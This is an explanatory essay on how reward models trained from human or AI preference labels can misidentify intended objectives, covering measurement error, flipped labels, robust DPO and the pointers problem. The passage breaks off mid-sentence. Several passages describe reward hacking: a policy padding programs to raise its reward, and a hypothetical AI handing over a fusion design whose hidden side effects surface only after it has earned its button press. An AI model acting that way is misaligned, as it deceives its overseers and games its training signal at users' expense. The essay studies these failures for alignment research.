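# Inferring intended objectives when the value-relevant variables are unobserved

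## Learning an objective from stand-ins for what people value

Companies train AI systems such as chat assistants and coding agents partly on judgements of their outputs. A person compares two answers, a test suite passes or fails a program, or a second AI system marks the work of the first. Each judgement is a proxy, an observed quantity that developers use in place of something they care about but cannot directly see. The intended objective is what the people training or supervising a system want it to achieve, as opposed to what the training process scores. A value-relevant variable is a feature of the outcome that matters to them, such as whether an answer is true. Statisticians and econometricians have long studied data in which the variable of interest is missing or badly measured, and their results bear on AI training because its central step is a regression.

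### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good human-written answers. An evaluator is a person or AI judge who rates or compares outputs. The evaluator receives a prompt x and two answers, a and b, and picks one, and the recorded pick is called a label. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

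The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, a). The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward answer wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 it wins 95%. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, the reward gap is the same weighted sum of feature differences, and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression of choices on those differences. In practice the features come from inside a language model (4,096 numbers per answer in LLaMA 7B). Adding the same amount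 to every answer's reward leaves the gaps, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can determine only differences in reward.

Last, the developers train the policy, the AI system's way of choosing outputs, to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. They include the penalty because a policy that moves too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

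Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model from this pipeline but keeps the Bradley–Terry link between choices and rewards. Some developers replace the human evaluator with an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. Others use automatic checks such as unit tests. These substitutes cost less and make different mistakes, but a judge's score or a passed test is still a stand-in for what the developers wanted.

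### A coding assistant, and three ways to lose a variable

Liu and colleagues discuss a comparison from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbot answers, in which the question was who the president of South Africa is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The evaluator preferred the second answer, which was correct, much longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these features led to the preference.

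The example used from here on has the same structure. A coding assistant receives a request and writes a program. Let C equal 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is not, and suppose that its value depends on C alone. Nobody sees C when the labels come in, because a program can run perfectly on every case anyone tries and fail on the next one. Two other things are visible. S is a noisy sign of correctness, such as the share of a few quick tests that the program passes; a correct program can fail a badly written test, and a wrong one can pass them all. L is the length of the answer. A simple reward model is then

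r = w_S · S + w_L · L,

and the developers hope that a policy trained to raise r will also raise C.

A value-relevant variable can be missing from this process because the evaluator does not see it. For example, the evaluator may read only the assistant's summary of an error log, not the full log. Evaluators can also overlook evidence that is on the screen. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that people with little time attend to what is easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence.

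Relevant information can also be lost between the evaluator and the reward model. For example, an evaluator may know that the client runs an old version of the programming language, and reject programs that need a newer one. The labels reflect that knowledge, but it is missing from the text that the reward model receives. The data then shows the same kind of program being preferred at some times and rejected at others, with no recorded reason.

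In other cases, nobody has recorded the value-relevant variable. For example, no evaluator knows whether the program will corrupt a customer's files in eight months, and the answer isn't in any log. Somebody has to take a new measurement or make an assumption. Showing the evaluator more of the existing evidence can help with an unread log, and giving the reward model more input can help with the client's old software, but neither helps here.

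### Values as functions of unobserved variables

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that most of what people value is, like correctness, not directly observable. The paper models a person as an idealised agent with a causal model of the world and a utility function u(X) over the variables X in that model. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Most of the variables are latent, so the agent has to infer them. Trees, cars and other people's happiness, for example, are all inferred from light and sound. The agent cares about the true values of these variables, as a person wants their friends to be happy and not just look happy. But the agent can act only on its estimate, E[u(X)], so its choices and rankings carry information only about that estimate.

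Wentworth illustrates the gap with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. Few of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. When a picture of a news broadcast shows mass graves, the person ranks the world lower. An AI fitted to these rankings may learn the objective of keeping mass killings out of the news. A related difficulty is that someone may care about the happiness of people they will never meet or affect. This concern changes none of their choices, so the choices give no evidence of how strong it is.

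A further, more contentious step in the argument is that a latent variable belongs to a person's model of the world, and the world may contain nothing that matches it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

The strongest of several objections in the comments under the post is that a highly capable AI will understand what people mean by their words, so they can pick out the right variable by naming it. On this view, the remaining problem is motivating the AI to care about that variable. The objection has more force now than it had in 2020, when no language model could hold a useful conversation about whether a program was correct. Wentworth replied that the AI's understanding is not enough, because the training signal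 also has to target the right thing. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may understand exactly what the person wants and still provide a design with side effects that nobody will notice until after the button press. This reply seems right for systems trained on labels. Even if a policy represents C perfectly well, training will still push it towards whatever earns the label.

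The ghost example poses less of a problem. Abram Demski (2021), in a follow-up also titled *The Pointers Problem*, observes that someone who believes in ghosts usually has some disposition to revise their values on learning that there are none, and an AI could learn that disposition too. The difficulty remains only where people would not trust their own revision. Demski also proposes a standard for success that fits the statistical setting, which is that people should have grounds to believe that the AI's estimate of a latent variable correlates robustly with its true value. Correlation with people's own estimates is the wrong target, since an AI could achieve it by fooling them.

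Wentworth has since looked for conditions under which different minds would settle on the same latent variables. The 2025 update to *The Plan* describes partial results, using the energy of a gas as the model case. Molecular chaos destroys almost all the other information an observer could use for prediction. A commenter there doubts that concepts like love or humour, which may depend on how human minds work, will come as naturally to an AI. Program correctness is probably more like the energy of a gas than like humour, so the coding example is a fairly easy case.

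### Prediction and the variables behind it

A reward model that predicts fresh labels well has not necessarily found what evaluators care about. Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data, and mis-specified if no setting does. With a well-specified model, and under some technical conditions, maximising predictive accuracy leads to the true parameters as the data grow. A mis-specified model may have no true parameters to find. For example, if a straight line is fitted to points on a quadratic curve, the slope of the best line depends on which stretch of the curve the points came from. Unlike overfitting, which comes from having too little data, this problem persists however many points there are.

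The danger grows when the model includes an unobserved variable with an appealing name, such as "utility". Economists explain purchases with discrete choice models, in which each consumer has an unobserved utility for each product. Steinhardt imagines fitting such a model to drink purchases without data on the outdoor temperature. People want cold drinks on warm days, so the fitted model may attribute the effect of temperature to a recorded variable that correlates with it. The model may also become less certain about utilities, or estimate them as closer together so that chance explains more of the switching between drinks. Steinhardt expects a mixture of these in practice. The model can still predict purchases well while its "utility" diverges from anyone's actual preferences. A reward model is also a discrete choice model, in which the products are programs and the missing variable is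 the client's unrecorded software.

Some direct evidence suggests that the Bradley–Terry formula is mis-specified for real votes. Under the formula, the log odds of a preference (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal the reward gap, so they must sum to zero around any cycle in which A meets B, B meets C and C meets A. Xing checked this on 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Even so, using the best single score for each model lost only 0.0034 bits of predictive information per comparison, which a developer watching accuracy would hardly notice. The finding is a little fragile, since counting ties as half-wins weakens it to p = 0.06. Pooling voters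 and prompts could also produce cycles without any lapse in voters' attention.

Steinhardt and Owain Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the argument to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions made about that person. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew the opening hours must infer that they wanted a walk.

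Steinhardt and Evans work through the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing brings a reward R, and each day of delay subtracts a tiny amount, so a perfectly rational Alice would write on the first day or never. They first fitted a model that allows only for random slips from rationality. After six days of delay, it assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper, with R less than 1. When she finally wrote it, the estimate of R rose only to about where it had begun, because the model treated the whole sequence as noise. Given the same data, a second model that also allowed Alice to overweight the present never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

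A theory that gets someone's goal wrong can even predict their actions more accurately than one that gets it right. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. The theory that they enjoy boredom predicts 99% of their actions, and a theory with the right goal but slightly wrong details may do worse. Steinhardt and Evans concede that finer-grained data, such as how the person goes about the task, might reveal the difference, but they doubt that it would do so reliably.

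Steinhardt suggests requiring a model to predict well in many counterfactual situations as well as the observed one. The joint post describes a case where this fails. Bob smokes, and would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances and may still be false. A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that a capable learner would move on from a straight line to a quadratic and find that it fits. This is a good answer for the curve-fitting example, where the rival models predict different data, but it doesn't help with Bob if the rival theories of what he values predict the same behaviour everywhere.

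### Identification and estimation

Econometricians would treat Bob's case as a question of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value. Estimation concerns how close one can get to that value with the data at hand. Identification should be settled first because, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour generate data with the same distribution. No procedure that works from the data alone can tell them apart, however large the sample.

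A person's choices alone don't determine the patience, rewards and beliefs behind them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the numbers needed to describe each side. With 10 situations and 3 possible actions in each, the choice probabilities supply 20 numbers, but the explanation has 321 unknowns. Outside knowledge can close part of the gap. If researchers know the reward, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, they can recover beliefs under reasonable restrictions. A preference for simple explanations is not enough. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that such a preference still allows badly wrong values, including the true ones with their sign reversed.

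Preference labels have the same trouble in a form that one can check by hand. Xing writes the log odds of a choice as

log odds = η + β · Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the evaluator would find after full deliberation, β is the attention that the comparison receives, and η is a default leaning, such as a taste for the longer answer. Suppose evaluators choose a long program over a short one 55% of the time, which makes the log odds about 0.2. All of these accounts fit exactly:

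| η (default) | β (attention) | Δ (true difference) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | The programs are nearly equal in value |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2 | The long program is much better, and evaluators barely noticed |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −2 | The long program is much worse, and a taste for length outweighed what they noticed |

Xing calls the near-tie "hard because close" and the unnoticed difference "hard because hidden". A million more votes would settle whether the figure is 55.0% or 55.1%, but neither they nor a larger reward model would rule out any of the three accounts. Assuming that there are no default leanings can narrow the possibilities, because the majority then indicates which option is better, though not by how much.

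The problem is only one of estimation when there is no default, β is known, and the task is to tell which of two programs is better when the difference between them has a known size δ. Xing shows that keeping the chance of error to 5% then takes at least 3.24/(βδ)² labels. That is 81 labels when βδ is 0.2. With a tenth of the attention, βδ falls to 0.02 and the minimum rises to 8,100 labels, which is expensive but possible for a developer with enough money.

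When the available data can't identify a quantity, estimating it requires a different kind of data or a defensible assumption. Response times are one possible source of such data. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars lay closer to a target angle. A single choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about how much closer one bar was, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Whether response times would work as well for code review, a very different task, is an open question.

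Another approach is to ask evaluators for more than comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models an answer's reward as a bell curve and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both its mean and its standard deviation. Two extra judgements per answer can, if each records whether the answer clears a fixed bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements place a program above the lower bar while 50% place it above the higher one. The mean is then 1, and the lower bar is one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is also 1. This calculation assumes that the reward follows a bell curve and that evaluators keep the two bars fixed from one answer to the next.

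## Random error and the weights it shrinks

Chance errors can distort what a reward model learns even when evaluators have no hidden biases and see all the evidence. For example, a tired evaluator may click the wrong button, or a test may fail because a server was slow. The distortion depends on whether the error is in the label or in a feature of the answer, and on whether the labels are numbers or choices.

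### Classical error in a feature

Numerical ratings make the simplest case. Suppose evaluators give each program a rating

V = βC + u,

where β is the effect of correctness on the rating and u is everything else that moves it. To keep the arithmetic simple, score a correct program as C = +1 and a wrong one as −1. If half the programs are correct, C has mean 0 and variance 1. The developers see only S = C + ε, the result of the quick tests, rescaled so that correct programs average +1 and wrong ones −1. The error ε is classical if it averages zero and is unrelated to C, to u and to any other variable in the model.

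The developers now regress V on S. With plenty of data, the fitted slope approaches the covariance of S and V divided by the variance of S. The error leaves the covariance at β · Var(C), because ε has no connection with anything in V. It does add to the variance of S, so

slope → β · Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(ε)) = βλ.

The fraction λ is the reliability ratio, the share of the measurement's variance that comes from the true variable. If the error also has variance 1, λ is 0.5 and the developers find half the true effect. This shrinking toward zero is called attenuation. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls it the "iron law of econometrics", since estimates are usually smaller than researchers expected. On a scatter plot, the error spreads the points only sideways, so the line through them becomes flatter.

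Noise in the rating is much less harmful. If careless evaluators add a random amount w to V, and w is unrelated to S, neither the covariance of S with the rating nor the variance of S changes. The slope is still right on average, but less precise. Developers can restore the precision by paying for more ratings, but this doesn't correct the bias from unreliable tests. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) makes the same point about machine learning. Attenuation persists even with perfect labels and perfectly balanced training data, and a model whose inputs are mostly noise predicts the mean for everything.

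More data does not correct the error caused by a noisy feature. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to its expected value, as van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods*, but that value is wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which preference labels came from an exact Bradley–Terry model and the reward was fitted to perturbed features. Extra comparisons reduced the sampling error but not the error due to the features.

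Developers who don't know the reliability ratio can still put limits on the true effect. Hausman shows that with classical error, the true effect lies between the fitted slope b and b/R², where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. With an R² of 0.3, which Hausman describes as common in data that compare many people or firms at one time, the upper limit is more than three times the lower.

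All of this requires the error to be classical, and pass/fail marks violate that condition. If the developers record only "pass" or "fail", a correct program can only be marked too low and a wrong one only too high, so the error depends on whether the program is correct.

### Berkson error

Suppose instead that the developers have no test results for individual programs. For each program, they record Z, the average correctness of all the programs written for the same request. The program's true correctness is then C = Z + error, where the error is unrelated to Z. Statisticians call this Berkson error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives an example from radon research, in which researchers assigned the area average to people who had no measurement of their own.

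Error is classical if it is unrelated to the true value, as with a thermometer that reads a little high or low at random, and Berkson if it is unrelated to the recorded value, as when every street in a city is recorded at the city's average temperature. Unlike classical error, Berkson error does not bias the slope of a linear regression, because the covariance of Z and V is β · Var(Z), and dividing by Var(Z) gives β. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* notes that both kinds of error still make real effects harder to detect.

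### A worthless feature with a positive weight

With two features, classical error does more than shrink a weight. Let value depend on correctness alone, so V = C, and let the sign S have error variance 1 as before. Length L has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, perhaps because correct programs handle more special cases. Length itself is worth nothing. The developers look for the weights that best predict V from S and L. At the best weights, the leftover error is uncorrelated with both features, which gives two equations:

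2 w_S + 0.5 w_L = 1
0.5 w_S + w_L = 0.5

The 2 is the variance of S, the 1 beside w_L is the variance of L, and each 0.5 on the left is the covariance of S and L. The right-hand sides are the covariances of S and L with value. The solution is w_S = 3/7, or about 0.43, and w_L = 2/7, or about 0.29.

For prediction, this is the best possible weighted sum. The tests are unreliable, and among programs with the same test result, longer ones are correct more often. Including length raises the share of variance explained from 50% to 57%, and the improvement will hold on any amount of new data of the same kind.

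The reward is wrong as a guide to writing programs. Adding comments and redundant checks until a program is one standard deviation longer raises its reward by 0.29 without changing its true value. Turning a wrong program into a correct one raises S by 2 on average, which raises the reward by 0.86, about as much as three standard deviations of padding.

The size of the false weight depends on how reliable the sign is:

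| Reliability ratio of the sign | Weight on the sign | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With perfect tests, length drops out. Once the reliability ratio falls below 0.4, length gets more weight than the tests do.

A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because regressing correctness C on the fitted reward r = 0.43 S + 0.29 L would give a slope of exactly 1. The leftover C − r is uncorrelated with r, so r has Berkson error as a measure of correctness. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term reward misidentification for rewards that predict held-out preferences well, for instance through irrelevant correlates, but lead to poor behaviour when a policy maximises them. Classical error in one feature is enough to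 produce such a reward, even if nobody is biased.

Instrumental variables can remove the false weight, given a second set of tests whose errors are independent of the first set's. The arithmetic also assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated to program length. If long programs tend to look better than they are, the error is systematic and the false weight can be even larger.

### Flipped labels

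Preference labels are choices, and with choices even noise in the label causes bias. Suppose that evaluators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, but that a random share e of the labels then flips, through wrong clicks or recording errors. If the better program would win with probability p, it wins in the data with probability

(1 − e) p + e (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) p + e.

A reward model fitted to this data learns the gap that corresponds to the observed probability. With e = 0.1:

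| True reward gap | True win rate | Observed win rate | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 2.2 |

Small gaps shrink by about a fifth, and a gap of 4 shrinks by half. No gap can appear larger than 2.2, because even a perfect program loses 10% of its comparisons with a useless one. More generally, when errors are unrelated to the features, a feature's effect on the observed probability falls short of its true effect in proportion to the sum of the two error rates (here, 2e), as *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* describes.

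The uneven shrinkage also makes the learned gaps inconsistent with one another. If program A beats B by 2 and B beats D by 2, then A beats D by 4. The learned gaps are 1.4, 1.4 and 2.0, which no three scores can reproduce because 1.4 and 1.4 do not add up to 2.0. Random flips are therefore another possible source of the small cyclic component that Xing found in the Chatbot Arena votes.

Flips may also be more common in one direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a separate flip rate for each direction. Suppose evaluators always pick the program shown first when they prefer it, but also pick it by mistake in 20% of the cases where they prefer the second. If the two programs are equally good, the first then wins 60% of the time and appears better by 0.4. Shuffling the order cancels this error on average, but not errors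 that favour something in the answer itself, such as its length.

### The unit of reward

Variation in taste shrinks reward gaps too, without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the reward gap in a particular comparison is g + u, where g comes from the recorded features and u is a random amount that differs between evaluators or occasions and is unrelated to those features. In a linear regression, u would join the noise in the outcome and leave the slope alone. In a logistic regression it makes the coefficients smaller, as *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster* notes for patients grouped by hospital. The usual approximation, from Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988), is

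learned gap ≈ g / √(1 + 0.35 · Var(u)).

If u has a standard deviation of 2, a gap of 2 appears as about 1.3.

Random error shrinks the weights because the Bradley–Terry model has no natural unit of value. A reward gap of 1 means only that the higher-reward option is chosen 73% of the time, so rewards are measured in units of the randomness in people's choices. When choices become more random for any reason, the same difference in value produces a smaller reward gap. Unlike flips, this kind of variation divides all the gaps by roughly the same number, so the ratios between the weights barely change.

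For some uses the unit makes no difference. If developers have the model write 20 answers and keep the one with the highest reward, dividing every reward by two would not change which answer they keep.

It does matter when training penalises distance from a starting policy. With τ for the strength of the penalty and π₀ for the starting policy, the best policy is

π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(r(x, a) / τ).

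Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write either of two programs, and τ = 1. With the true gap of 2, the trained policy writes the better program 88% of the time. If 10% of the labels are flipped, developers learn a gap of 1.4, and the trained policy writes the better program 80% of the time. If every gap had shrunk by the same factor, developers could compensate by lowering τ by that factor, and many would do so unknowingly when they tuned τ for good results.

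No such adjustment works when the noise differs between kinds of prompt. Suppose evaluators judge simple web pages without error but flip 30% of their labels on database code. A true gap of 2 comes out as 2 for web pages and 0.63 for database code, so with τ = 1 the policy writes the better web page 88% of the time and the better database code 65% of the time. Lowering τ to about 0.31 would bring database code up to 88%, but the policy would then choose the better web page 99.8% of the time, far more often than the developers intended. Training changes the policy least where evaluators are least reliable, and in programming those may well be the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

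Liu and colleagues describe models that address this by multiplying the reward gap by a reliability factor for each evaluator. The factor can also vary with the type of prompt, but then the model has to hold something constant across types, for example by assuming that correctness has the same value in both. Without such an assumption, the developers again face Xing's problem of telling hidden differences from small ones.

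### Losses that correct for flips

Developers can account for the flips by fitting (1 − 2e) σ(gap) + e to the labels instead of σ(gap). If e is right, the fitted gaps are the true ones. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton showed in 1998 that this approach gives consistent estimates for binary choices. It can also recover the error rates from the same data if the rates in the two directions sum to less than 1.

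This recovery relies on the pairs where one answer is obviously better. An 80% win rate fits a gap of 1.4 with no flips just as well as a gap of 2 with 10% flips. Only a ceiling, such as a win rate that never passes 90% however lopsided the comparison, points to flips. Liu and colleagues explain that near-certain comparisons carry little information about the reward, so a developer who is short of money would leave them out and lose the best evidence about the flip rate. The correction also assumes that the ceiling is due to slips. If it is due to a minority with different tastes, the correction removes a real disagreement.

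Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, takes a different route. It modifies the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write L(w, l) for the usual loss when the label puts answer w above answer l. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, robust DPO replaces it with

[(1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e).

If the true order is w over l, the recorded label matches it with probability 1 − e and reverses it with probability e. Averaging the corrected loss over these two cases cancels the L(l, w) terms and leaves exactly L(w, l). At e = 0.5 the labels are pure noise and the denominator is zero. One drawback is that the minus sign lets the training algorithm lower the corrected loss on a single recorded pair without limit by widening the gap, so a model large enough to memorise its training pairs may fit them too confidently.

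Label smoothing, used in cDPO, trains on the mixture (1 − e) L(w, l) + e L(l, w). Developers sometimes use it to counter flips, but it makes the shrinkage worse, because the flips have already moved the fitted probabilities toward one half and smoothing moves them further. With e = 0.1, a true gap of 2 is estimated as about 1.1, compared with 1.4 without any correction.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested robust DPO and label smoothing under favourable conditions, giving both methods the true flip rate. It flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a separate reward model to compare each trained policy with one trained on the unflipped labels. A score of 50 means that the two are equally good. Ordinary DPO fell from 45.9 with 10% flips to 34.5 with 30%. Averaged over the flip rates, ordinary DPO scored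 40.7, robust DPO 45.3 and label smoothing 36.8, so robust DPO recovered about half of the loss. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs that seem unreliable, scored between 53.4 and 55.1.

Scores above 50 mean that the method did better on flipped labels than ordinary DPO did on the original ones. Undoing the added flips could at best make the two equal, so the method must be doing something else as well. It may also discount errors in the original labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of held-out UltraFeedback labels, though either the model or the label could be wrong in each case.

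Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose losses that amount to the flip formula with one rate for the whole dataset. They flipped labels in two public datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries, and had GPT-5 compare the trained models' outputs with those of the model before preference training. For Llama-3.2-3B on dialogues, the win rate of ordinary DPO fell from 85.4% to 69.8% when they flipped 40% of the labels. With their loss it fell from 90.8% to 85.6%, and robust DPO did nearly as well, at 84.4%.

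Their results also bear on the unit of reward. In a separate test, they used reward models only to pick the best of 20 answers, a choice that doesn't depend on the reward's scale. With 20% flips and no correction, the win rate fell by less in this test than under DPO in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. This would be expected if shrinkage causes part of the harm to DPO, but four comparisons are weak evidence.

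Wang and colleagues treat the flip rate as a setting to tune, because nobody knows it for real data. They cite a range of 20% to 40%, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real noise between 5% and 20%. Their proof that overstating the rate is harmless assumes that the better answer would always win if there were no flips, but under the Bradley–Terry model it would still sometimes lose. If the true gap is 2 and there are no flips, a developer who assumes a rate of 0.1 will learn a gap of 3.7. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, no finite gap can explain the observed 80% win rate, so the fitted gap grows without limit. Overstating the rate preserves the order of the two answers but distorts the scale, which the correction was meant to restore.

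A single flip rate is also unrealistic, since people slip more often on long or confusing answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2026) uses the same likelihood but lets the rate vary from pair to pair. The method estimates this rate by logistic regression on features such as the lengths of the two answers and how confidently the policy separates them. When the estimated rate exceeds one half, training treats the label as reversed. On the HH Golden dataset with 40% flips, a small model trained by ordinary DPO identified the better answer in 58.6% of clean test pairs, compared with 98.8% for one trained with the correction.

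However, the test suited the method because the researchers had created the flips with a logistic rule of the same form as the method's. The estimated flip probabilities correlated at 0.935 with the actual ones. When the researchers added no flips, leaving only the noise already in the data, the correction raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1% but barely changed the win rate of the generated answers (67.0% before and 66.9% after). Real mistakes may not follow any simple rule. And if evaluators seem to choose long answers too often, we can't tell from the labels alone whether they are making mistakes or like long answers.

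Identifying individual flipped labels without such a rule is hard. *PLC-DPO* reports that, with 20% of labels flipped, its estimated flip probability was higher for a random flipped pair than for a random unflipped pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Whether noise makes estimates conservative

When a linear regression has one noisy feature with classical error, the noise shrinks the estimated effect on average. Researchers often treat noise as a reason to trust a finding more, arguing that if an effect shows up despite poor measurement, the true effect must be even larger. Van Smeden and colleagues stress that this is right only on average, since any one dataset can give an estimate that is too high by chance. If researchers report only the estimates that pass a significance test, those estimates may be too high as a group.

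With a second feature, the argument fails even on average, as the 0.29 on length shows. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) demonstrates this failure with simulated data for 120 summer days, on which heat drives both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the actual temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability ratio of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, the link between sales and deaths was statistically significant 92% of the time.

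Larger samples make this worse, because they make the false effect more likely to reach statistical significance. With correlations of only 0.2 and a fairly high reliability ratio of 0.8, a study of 30,000 people would still find a non-existent effect 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Preference datasets are often at least this large; UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training pairs. A highly significant weight on length is therefore poor evidence that evaluators care about length.

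Flips that are equally common everywhere do pull every reward gap toward zero, so the claim holds in that case. But an underestimate is not always cautious. Suppose a security flaw lowers a program's value by 2, and the reward model's only feature is a flaw scanner with a reliability ratio of 0.5. The model learns a penalty of 1. A policy trained on that reward will accept a flaw in exchange for any improvement worth more than 1, including improvements worth less than the 2 lost to the flaw.

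## Systematic error when evaluators see only part of the result

Many US health systems use algorithms to help choose patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict each patient's costs in the following year. Insurance claims record costs well, but health has no single precise measure.

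The researchers compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The hospital spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons include barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it reproduced this spending gap because it predicted costs accurately. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off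 with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also tested different labels by training new models in the same way to predict total cost, avoidable cost or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. The patients with the top 3% of scores accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the total-cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model. The share of Black patients in that top group differed much more, nearly doubling from 14.1% to 26.7%, although both models used the same information about each patient.

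### Averaging biased labels

Error is systematic if it depends on the output being judged, the evaluator or the system under test. Suppose several evaluators rate the same program, and write the label that evaluator j gives to program i as

Y_ij = V_i + b_i + u_ij.

V_i is the program's true value and u_ij is a random slip that averages zero. The bias b_i is an error that all the evaluators make about this program, perhaps because its summary sounds confident. Averaging n labels shrinks only the slips, so the expected squared error is

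b_i² + Var(u) / n.

If b_i is 0.5 and the slips have variance 1, the squared error is 1.25 with one label, 0.35 with ten and 0.26 with a hundred, and it never falls below 0.25. The extra labels also make the wrong answer look more certain. With a hundred labels, the usual 95% interval extends only 0.2 on either side of the average and almost always misses the true value.

Collecting more comparison labels can make the result worse. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer the worse of two programs because they cannot see its faults. A single evaluator picks the worse program 60% of the time, but a majority vote picks it 75% of the time with 11 evaluators and 98% of the time with 101.

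A bias that is the same for every program cancels out when evaluators compare two programs. Bias does harm when it varies with something the policy can change, such as the tone of a summary.

Giving the reward model more inputs can also make its rankings worse. Suppose evaluators' ratings equal C + 0.4 L, where C is correctness and L is length, and length is worthless and unrelated to correctness. A model that receives accurate measures of both will learn a weight of 0.4 on length, but one that receives only correctness will rank the programs properly, even though it predicts the ratings less well. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this issue in the hospital case, considering the choice of both risk factors and label.

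### How a recorded outcome comes to differ from the target

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a causal diagram to classify the ways a recorded proxy Y can differ systematically from the target Y*. They call these differences target variable bias and identify five sources. One source, outcome measurement error, covers cases like the hospital's, in which the recorded quantity is a distorted version of the one that matters. It can arise in any task, including ordinary rating of answers.

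The other four arise when someone's decision affects the outcome. Suppose a reviewer decides which programs to deploy, and the developers later use crash reports as labels:
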